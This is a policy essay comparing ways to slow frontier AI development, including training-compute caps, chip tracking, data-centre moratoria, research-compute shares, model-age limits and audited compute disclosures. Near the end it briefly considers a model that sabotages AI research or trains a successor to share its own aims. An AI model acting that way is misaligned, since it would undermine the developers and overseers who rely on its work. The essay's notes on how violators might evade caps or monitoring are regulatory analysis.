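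Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it is suddenly repealed or evaded and developers can then return to roughly where they would have been without it. A ceiling that rises gradually avoids the first condition. The second may fail because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, and each new model brings in revenue, investors and staff. A company that has skipped two generations of models lacks that experience and money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that catch-up would also be slow because larger build-outs of compute take longer, though this doesn't apply if the company finished its data centres during the pause.

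History offers little support for a strong rebound. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and faster growth followed. The search found only one, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and resumed in earnest in 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

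The comparison with AI is imperfect, because very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI is a major market for advanced chips. If AI companies bought fewer chips, chip makers would have less reason and less money to improve them. A long restriction could therefore slow the growth of the overhang it creates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models a similar effect on methods, in which investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows that progress too. The model assumes that AI could not keep accelerating its own software without more compute. If it could, new methods would continue to accumulate during a limit on hardware.

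A second reply is that compute is already scarce. If a rule stopped companies from using chips for research, customers would probably want them for inference, so idle chips would not pile up during the pause. But this partly undermines the first reply, because if customers take every chip that researchers give up, orders don't fall and chip makers keep improving their products. A company could also move chips back from inference to training fairly quickly.

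A recent episode suggests that AI can sometimes catch up. If gw is right that stored-up research explains the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, an overhang had built up without any rule. AI Impacts found a similar pattern in optical cables, where one new generation needed three simultaneous changes and then brought performance back to the trend. AI Impacts doesn't count such cases, because the obstacle was technical and not an outside ban. Still, such cases show that unused improvements can accumulate.

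A rebound is harder to dismiss after a short freeze than after a long one, because investors won't leave and chip makers won't change their plans within six months, but both might happen within five years.

### Fit and ease of checking

Restricting the wrong activity does harm without reducing the risk. A flat tax on every token that a model processes would make AI more expensive for translators and hospitals, but a company could still build a dangerous model and use it internally. The same tax would address unemployment more directly, because job losses depend on how widely businesses use AI, but it would fall on tools that help workers as well as those that replace them. A ban on data centres would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses much less risk.

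How well a mechanism fits also depends on how harm grows. A hard limit is better suited to a risk that appears abruptly above some level, and a tax to one that rises steadily.

The activities that are easiest to measure don't always correspond most closely to the risk. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Carlsmith is most concerned about methods. Data centres are large, use a lot of power and depend on chips from a few suppliers, while a small team can improve an algorithm without anyone outside noticing. A government might be satisfied that a rival had built no new data centres and still not know whether the rival was running a secret research project on hidden chips.

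Approving new models is even harder between states. Within one country, a company can show a regulator a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough) and trust the regulator to keep the company's secrets. An international inspectorate would employ people from rival states, and each government would expect its rivals' inspectors to pass on what they saw. Those secrets could help hidden projects and shorten how long a pause could hold. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted inspection might help, and thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on compute for at least a few years if it tightened them as methods improved, but enforcing them for decades looks much more doubtful.

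### Careful and careless developers

A restriction can delay dangerous AI and still make it more likely that a careless company builds it first. In 2023 Stein-Perlman named four variables that decide whether slowing AI makes it safer:

- the time until somebody deploys a system capable of causing a catastrophe
- how much of that time falls near the end, when such systems are close
- how safety-conscious the companies that build those systems are
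- how willing developers are to coordinate instead of racing

Because of the last two criteria, the choice of mechanism matters even when two proposals would cause the same delay. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP stops the leaders while the companies behind them catch up. Raising the price of compute slows everyone by roughly the same amount, and limiting the spread of ideas mostly slows the followers. A leader that loses its lead can't use it later for safety work.

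For this reason, Stein-Perlman approved of a strong global treaty, and of all the leading companies slowing down together once dangerous systems were near. Stein-Perlman thought it would have been a mistake for the same companies to slow down in 2023, or for the United States to impose a moratorium that year. Stein-Perlman warned that a slowdown is likely to do net harm if it isn't global, ends too early, is easy to evade, or holds back only the careful companies or even only the leading ones.

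The warning depends on assumptions that need rechecking for each proposal. It assumes that the leading companies are more careful than their pursuers, which was Stein-Perlman's impression of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. If they aren't, letting the others catch up does less harm. It also assumes that the most valuable time hadn't yet arrived. Some readers disputed that even then, and the employees' letter of 2026 suggests that automated AI research may now be close. Critics also replied that a national moratorium could be the first step towards an international one. The warning doesn't rule out every partial measure, but anyone proposing one should be able to say which developers would gain ground and how they are likely to behave.

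### Adjustability

Nobody knows where the critical window is, so a rule that people can revise is more likely to be strict at the right time than a fixed halt, which allows one guess about when to start and one about when to stop. For example, a ceiling could rise on a schedule, or a tax rate could change each year. Leicht calls halting progress only to resume it in a worse position a "blunder" and prefers that governments be able to choose the speed.

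In Carlsmith's view, the same checks should also apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to pass them. He advises against thinking of restraint as a single pause in which researchers solve the problem once and for all. The standards might have to change if some developers ignore the restriction and are catching up.

Governments more often replace restrictions than remove them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences introduced a temporary ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the ban after the Asilomar conference in 1975. Scientists later relaxed some of them, but the rules remain tighter than before the ban. AI Impacts uses the case to argue that bans rarely end suddenly and completely, which makes a rebound less likely. The case would do little to reassure people who fear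 that a pause would become permanent.

### Lost benefits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a father who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Anyone who supports a delay has to accept that some people may die waiting for a treatment.

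The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against long delays. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, those who die during each year of waiting miss that benefit. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by enough to outweigh that loss. The best length of delay therefore depends on how fast the risk is falling, and a short delay may be best even if the initial risk is 99%.

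Carlsmith accepts the logic but expects it to allow a longer delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, another year of delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks early safety research could easily achieve that each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

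Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls to 15% after one year of delay, 13% after two and 12.5% after three. The third year's half-point reduction is less than the 0.75% of living people who die in a year, but five times the 0.1% risk to civilisation from other causes. Somebody who counts only people alive today would therefore stop after two years, while anyone who also cares about future generations would continue. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight, but warns that demanding near-certainty before lifting a pause could do more harm than good. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, might also grow during the pause.

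These calculations assume a pause that delays only dangerous systems. A poorly targeted mechanism also delays harmless ones, so it holds back more of AI's benefits for the same reduction in risk.

### Government power and political feasibility

Any mechanism that can stop a powerful company gives somebody the authority to do it. Carlsmith is less worried about this within one country, because a regulator can forbid a dangerous system without owning one. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. The risk of concentrating power is greater between countries, where there is no neutral regulator and governments may end up merging their AI projects or letting one dominant state impose the rules by force. Carlsmith lists concentration of power and losing ground to authoritarian countries among the main ways restraint could do more harm than good.

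How much a pause mechanism would concentrate power depends partly on its design. Several independent bodies could share oversight, the powers could expire unless legislators renew them, and the public could see how officials use them. Carlsmith adds that unrestrained AI development may also concentrate power, in a few companies or one government, and that a slowdown might give other institutions time to prepare. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

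Carlsmith thinks strong international measures are unlikely, but that people who dismiss restraint as impossible give up too early. Political will could change as the effects of AI become obvious, and the Allies in the Second World War mobilised 60 to 80 million people once they took a threat seriously. The incentives may also favour restraint more than they seem to. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if your rival rushes, but raises it from 10% to 50% if your rival holds back. Each side does best to match the other, so an agreement that both trust could hold, but it fails if one side doesn't believe in the risk at all.

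Another objection is that campaigning for restraint wastes effort. Carlsmith replies that even an unlikely policy can be worth working on if extra effort improves its chances enough, but that this doesn't justify abandoning technical safety research, which could matter with or without a pause.

Leicht, writing in November 2026, thinks that both Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to constrain AI progress, with or without a deal with China. Leicht sees a greater danger that they will have no good mechanism ready and will shut down a laboratory or ban new models instead. To be feasible, a mechanism must also survive after it is enacted. If a court strikes down a ceiling on training, the restriction ends at once, and the rebound is larger than if the ceiling had been lifted gradually.

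### Where the criteria conflict

A schedule that gains more useful time can also create more overhang. In the example, running at half speed through the critical window takes two years. Capability rises from 60 to 70 in that time, but without the restriction it would have reached 80. The resulting gap is ten points, compared with five for the six-month freeze. If the slowdown also weakened demand for chips, so that reachable capability rose by seven points a year instead of ten, the gap would be four points. Whether the better schedule is also harder to enforce therefore depends partly on how chip makers and researchers respond to it.

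Verifying compliance with a pause conflicts with preventing abuse, because it requires surveillance powers that a government could misuse. A limit on compute requires inspectors in data centres. To be confident that nobody is improving algorithms in secret, a government would have to watch researchers much more closely, and Carlsmith finds the necessary surveillance frightening in itself. A weaker rule that people begin to evade after a few years may be preferable, even though it gains less time.

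A government can tighten an adjustable rule to punish a company or loosen it to please one. Fixing the schedule in advance limits that discretion but commits everyone to an early guess about where the window lies. Legislators face a similar choice over when to create the powers. If they wait for clear evidence of danger, they may have no working mechanism when they need one, but if they act early, officials may use the new authority where another tool would have been better.

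An agreement among only the willing companies may be the easiest to reach but the worst for the balance between developers. The companies that sign are likely to be those that already take the risks seriously, and they would slow down while less careful companies continued. Waiting for every company to agree would let the careful ones keep their lead, but they may spend the critical period racing.

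## Limits on training runs, chips and data centres

A cap on training compute forbids anyone to use more than a stated number of operations to train one model. An inspector can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it begins, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely, has produced an unusually detailed draft of such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would keep AI training below a fixed scale, possibly for decades.

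### Counting operations and catching breaches

The draft has three thresholds:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, inspectors' approval, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

The main limit is below the amount of computation used to train leading models even in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

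Every process that adjusts a model's parameters counts as training, including reinforcement learning. A company therefore can't avoid the cap by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage, as it could under a limit on pretraining loss. It also can't lower its total by using lower-precision arithmetic, because the rule counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Running one model to generate training data for another doesn't adjust any parameters, so a company could use a great deal of compute that way and still report a small training run. The draft addresses this indirectly, because its list of approved methods also covers how developers generate data. Any such rule must also add up successive runs on the same model, or a company could split the training into runs that each stay under the cap.

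Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations starts, the host government must submit the code, the data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve in writing. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model, and can stop the run if the model shows worrying abilities. A government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it.

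Reporting rules don't catch secret training runs, so the draft also restricts who may hold chips without supervision. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, which adds up to 10^22 in a week. A hidden group just below the size limit would need two years to reach the main cap of 10^24 operations, but only 73 days to reach the limit of 10^23 on further training. A violator could start that further training from one of the many capable models whose parameters developers have published.

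Inside the declared facilities, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 methods, chips exchange much more data during training, so slow cables between them allow inference but prevent training. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. These measures wouldn't stop a government from openly breaking the agreement, so the coalition would then rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the project by other means.

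### The Compute Pause Button

PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma and a group of mostly independent researchers would build more of the enforcement into the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their design a Compute Pause Button. It has three parts:

- The technical part modifies hardware. Chips could have a built-in ceiling on operations, stop working without a valid licence, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. Further locks would restrict where a model can run.
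- The tracing part follows chips and key materials from the factory to the user, with a worldwide registry, records of each change of hands and identity checks on buyers.
- The legal part consists of export controls and production quotas, and gives regulators the authority to use the other two.

Each part covers a weakness in the others. A limit built into new chips achieves little if developers can buy unregistered chips without it, and officials need legal power to seize unregistered chips for a registry to achieve much. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax, in which a code defines what people owe, employers withhold most of it in advance, and auditors later look for evasion.

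The technical controls are the least ready part, as their designers acknowledge. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that controls able to resist a competent state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might be available within months. They think engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips in another year or two, if the chips have already been located. A pause that began in 2027 would depend mainly on inspectors, though it could use fewer of them once better chips arrived.

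### Why capability rises under a fixed cap

Suppose that methods become g times as efficient each year, so that a run achieves what g times as many operations would have achieved a year earlier. After n years, a run at a cap of C operations is worth

C × gⁿ

operations at the original efficiency. To hold capability where it was, the cap has to fall to

C / gⁿ

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and g = 3, a developer could legally train a model after one year that would have needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. That figure rises to 9 × 10^26 after two years and 2.7 × 10^27, or 27 times the original cap, after three. To prevent this, regulators would have to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, a cut of almost 9% every month.

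The result depends heavily on g. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith also uses. Expressed as a yearly factor, the study's central estimate is 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| g | What a run at the cap is worth after three years | Cap needed to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6 times as much | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10^24 |
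| 5.3 | 150 times as much | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 (hypothetical) | 1,000 times as much | 10^23 |

The study was done before AI did much of the work of AI research, and it is plausible that g has risen since. The figures that companies published in late 2026 don't show whether it has. OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling faster, but that could be due to larger runs or better methods. Anthropic's small training runs show how much developers can now do with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, but not whether methods are improving faster. Anyone setting a cap today should therefore treat 3 as an old estimate of g that may be too low, and leave a margin for faster progress.

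An annual average also hides sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Another discovery of that size would let a 10^26 run achieve what now takes 7.2 × 10^26, before regulators could respond.

A fixed cap on training compute would still slow AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better methods multiply that growth by another three (g = 3), so the effective compute of the largest run grows 12- to 15-fold a year. If capability rises in proportion to the number of doublings in effective compute, as it roughly has, a cap that stops the growth in compute but doesn't restrict methods would leave progress at a little over two-fifths of its former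 pace. The true share could be smaller, because researchers may find fewer improvements without large runs to test them on, or larger, if companies move the compute they save into experiments.

### A falling cap or restricted research

One remedy for this erosion is to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues start with a low cap of 10^24 FLOP, which leaves more time before the first cut becomes urgent. At g = 3, just over four years pass before a run of that size can achieve what a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves today.

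A drawback of lowering the cap is that the rule gradually reaches ordinary computers. The largest group of chips allowed to go unmonitored has to shrink at the same rate as the cap, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and roughly half of one after three. The limit would at first concern a few hundred companies, but would later apply to university departments, small firms and some hobbyists. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

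Someone also has to decide on each cut to the cap. In the draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the American and Chinese governments both approve it. If either refuses, the old cap returns and capability keeps rising under it. If the cap instead fell on a schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it, the cuts would continue during a deadlock, but the schedule might be wrong. If regulators assumed g = 3 and the true value was 1.8, the cap after three years would be four to five times stricter than necessary.

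Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel run a broad set of tests and lower the compute cap whenever a model matches earlier results with less compute. The European Union already has a fast enough procedure for this, since the Commission can change the compute thresholds in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. But the panel can react only after someone has trained a more efficient model and shown it to them, so the cap will always be somewhat out of date. A developer who finds a more efficient method also has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

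The other remedy is to slow g itself. Under the MIRI draft, governments would stop research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also stop work on faster or more efficient AI chips and on training across scattered groups of chips, which would make hidden runs easier. Officials would class each restricted topic as prohibited or allowed under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research on prohibited topics. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, could continue as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

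Restrictions on AI research would burden science and free expression. The draft's closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out alone. Courts never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Restrictions on AI research would affect a much larger field, and people would also lose harmless benefits. A method that makes training cheaper for a dangerous project also makes it cheaper for a hospital, and a more efficient chip uses less electricity whatever it is running.

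Scher and colleagues think such a ban is enforceable partly because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. That argument has weakened since 2025. The draft assumes that running existing models does little to advance AI, and its designers warned that controls would have to cover inference too once AI could do a substantial part of the research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Watching every human expert would not reveal what a few thousand copies of a model were working on, which is one reason to consider capping research compute as well.

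### Chip production and electricity

Governments could also restrict the inputs to training runs. Chips are the obvious choice because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. A secret chip factory would have to replace all of these suppliers. However, China has its own supply chain, which is growing.

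The MIRI draft would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Sales between member states would normally be allowed, and sales to other countries refused. The American and Chinese governments could also cap total production each year. These limits are meant to lengthen the breakout time, which is the time a violator would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one. A state that left the agreement with a large stock of chips could begin training immediately, while one without chips would first have to build an industry to make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories. They decided against dismantling them because the world would also lose the use of existing AI.

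A cap on chip production does little to limit the use of chips that already exist. Under the assumptions that give 16 H100s two years to reach 10^24 operations, a data centre with 100,000 of them completes a run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. It could complete about thirty such runs a year without any new chips. Production limits are therefore useful in a long pause, because they prevent the next increase in scale, but they are a poor way to stop a run planned to start within months.

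Electricity is another bottleneck, and it has held up data centres even where nobody was trying to limit AI capability. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* reports that AEP Ohio, a utility, refused new data-centre connections until July 2025. In February 2026, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported an estimate by the data company Sightline Climate that up to half of the data-centre projects due that year could be late, partly for lack of power and grid equipment. Builders had not visibly started on as much as 11 gigawatts of that capacity. A government could deliberately cause the same delay by refusing connections, but that would not control whether companies used the electricity they did get to serve customers or to train a larger model.

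### Moratoria on data centres

Most of the actual restrictions that public opposition to AI has produced are on data centres. The main federal proposal, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, is still only a bill. Bernie Sanders's office presented it in March 2026 as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors (Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

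The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and protect electricity bills, the climate and local communities. American companies could not export chips or computers for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws.

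The ban on upgrading matters more for frontier development than the ban on new buildings, because without it a company could replace the chips in an existing centre with much faster ones. But the bill does not limit training in existing centres or specify a capability level, and it requires approval only for products before release. A company could train a model far more capable than today's and use it internally while complying with the bill. Congress could also meet all the conditions for ending the moratorium without anyone having shown that more capable AI is safe. The bill's opening findings quote the 2023 open letter and the superintelligence statement, but most of the conditions concern other problems.

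The bill's prospects have improved, but not enough to make it law soon. On 1 July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little support for it. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and two weeks later a group of current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the moratorium. Those quoted in *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) spoke about energy prices, the electricity grid, pollution and the general risks of AI. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino, *Daily on Energy*, 2026), and President Trump favours more data centres. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

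Congress has done more about electricity prices and permits. The House voted overwhelmingly for a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). On 3 December Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for infrastructure. But Hunter (2026) points out in *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* that data centres seldom need a federal permit, so states and localities keep most of the control.

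New York is the only state with a moratorium in force. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that suspends for up to a year certain environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The stated reasons are electricity bills, water and noise. The state has so far attracted few of the largest centres (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). Legislators want stricter rules, and their own bill was on its way to the governor at the start of December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* puts that bill's size limit at 20 megawatts. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

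Local governments have gone much further. Hunter counts more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states in early November, most often for one year. Councils adopted 73 in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November. Councils usually say they need time to write rules on land, water and energy. Edmond, Oklahoma, for instance, extended its moratorium to June 2027 for that reason.

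Local moratoria on data centres have had little effect on computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports a project-by-project review by the research firm SemiAnalysis. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity are in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. Most of the moratoria either don't apply to the planned site, cover a permit the builder doesn't need, or end too early to cause a delay. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about three weeks of new capacity at that rate. The figures exclude a pause by the Texas environmental regulator that could change them.

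Builders can also go elsewhere. Tilton (2026) observes in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* that bans are mostly in metropolitan areas, while more new facilities are going to rural ones. The AI Now Institute warns that developers may choose neighbouring states with weaker rules, which is one reason it is interested in federal action. A national ban would raise the same problem with other countries, which is presumably why Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez included the export ban.

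### Ordinary use and frontier training

Even a national moratorium that nobody could avoid would often reduce service to customers instead of slowing frontier development. Suppose a company uses 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for research, and plans to double both within a year. A moratorium keeps the total at 100 but lets the company decide how to divide it. The company can still raise research to the planned 80 if it leaves 20 for customers and raises prices. Customers such as translators and hospitals then lose two-thirds of their present supply, while frontier development continues on schedule. The company would lose revenue, and most companies would probably compromise, but one that expects the next model to decide the race has a strong reason to protect its research.

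The longer a moratorium lasts, the more it limits frontier training. If the largest run uses a tenth of a company's chips, runs can grow tenfold before they need all of them. At the recent growth rate of four to five times a year, that takes about a year and a half. A one-year moratorium would therefore end before it limited the largest runs, but one that lasted several years would start to limit them.

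A limit on a data centre's size doesn't separate training from answering customers' questions either. If an H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and networking, a 49-megawatt centre can hold about 33,000 of them. That centre would be just small enough to fall outside New York's order, and it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. A much larger centre might be used only to answer customers' questions.

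Restrictions on buildings have the advantage that buildings are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think nobody could conceal a site with more than 100,000 H100s, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 the search becomes difficult. Inspectors can see from the road whether construction has stopped, whereas a cap on training runs may require them to read a company's code, trust its own count of operations and enter a rival state's data centre. A ban on buildings is also much less sensitive to mistakes about g in one respect, since it takes no technical knowledge to tell whether construction is under way.

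Large data centres are easy to see, which makes them easier to monitor as well as to ban, and the and monitoring use is at least as valuable. If inspectors know where the large sites are, governments can let those sites serve customers but forbid large training runs there, which fits the risk much better than a ban. This requires access to the sites, which few governments have arranged. Until they do, a moratorium on construction could limit the number of sites to inspect later and the stock of chips available to anyone who broke a pause. This is the best reason for someone who wants a pause to support a moratorium. To serve that purpose, the moratorium should be national, last several years, target the largest sites and include a register of those already running. The local moratoria were designed to protect water supplies and electricity bills, and have none of these features.

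## Limits on the computing power and AI models used for AI research

A cap on training runs covers only a small part of the computing that goes into a new model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating data and other research. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending before listing in Hong Kong, the corresponding figures are 12.3% and 22.6%. These percentages measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. Three companies are a small sample, and the OpenAI figure is from before AI agents took over much of the research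 work.

Those experiments produce better methods, so a limit on research compute slows algorithmic progress as well as training. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls such a limit the closest thing to a speed brake. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that delaying only training runs creates an overhang of unused methods, which rivals could also steal. In Lifland's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while research continued delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure would be slightly higher.

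Barnett (2025) concluded in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that compute caps alone would probably not slow innovation much. The paper catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that each took to develop. These estimates can show which improvements could individually have been developed under a limit, but a cap on a company's total research compute would also reduce the number of ideas it could try, including those that fail. Barnett also found that the compute needed for the more compute-intensive improvements doubled every year, so a fixed limit would restrict research more over time.

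### Customers only, minimum shares and older models

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed three limits of this kind for the United States. The simplest is a full stop, in which every frontier company may use its compute only to serve outside customers and must leave any remaining chips idle. The government could order this with almost no preparation, and nobody could train a frontier model while the order lasted. Frontier capability would stay roughly level during that time, although engineers could still make existing models more efficient, so that the same chips could run more copies. The group regards the full stop as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that lets training resume.

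One such rule would set minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The customers' share would keep revenue coming in. The group would have companies agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, so that they couldn't use the customers' share for research indirectly.

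The group modelled the effect of these shares from the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI. It assumed that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, so companies would in effect have 10% for capability research. In the group's takeoff model, cutting research compute to a tenth slows progress by a factor of about six in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

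The third limit would let companies use as much compute as they liked, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could carry out or assist AI research. At the recent pace of 16.6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the models allowed to do research would be about 12 points behind the newest model. If automation tripled that pace, they would be about 37 points behind. The rule therefore restricts research more when progress is faster. In the group's model, progress is faster than under minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower at high ones. People who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically might accept the rule, because it would restrict research little if they are right.

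An age limit also delays the point at which a company relies on a model that could sabotage its research or train a successor to share the model's own aims. If the company releases a new model during the wait, the public gets access to it before the company uses it to develop the next one.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, so there are more precise estimates for shorter waits. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposal would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

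Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait holds up each generation of models before it can help build the next. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by about 19 months. That is probably too high, since the delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for the 14-day wait to 2.1 days for the 60-day wait.

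### Disclosing how companies use their compute

To enforce any of these limits, somebody outside the company has to know what its chips are doing. An age limit also requires this, because a company could run a forbidden model on chips that the auditors don't know about. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes regular disclosures that an independent auditor verifies, followed by a cap on the share of compute that goes into capability research.

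The company would first log every job on its chips, recording its chip-hours and, depending on the type of job, who ran it and which model, code or data it used. If an AI agent started further jobs, the log would link them to that agent. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. That would include experiments on methods, data generation, training, and the internal use of AI to support any of these.

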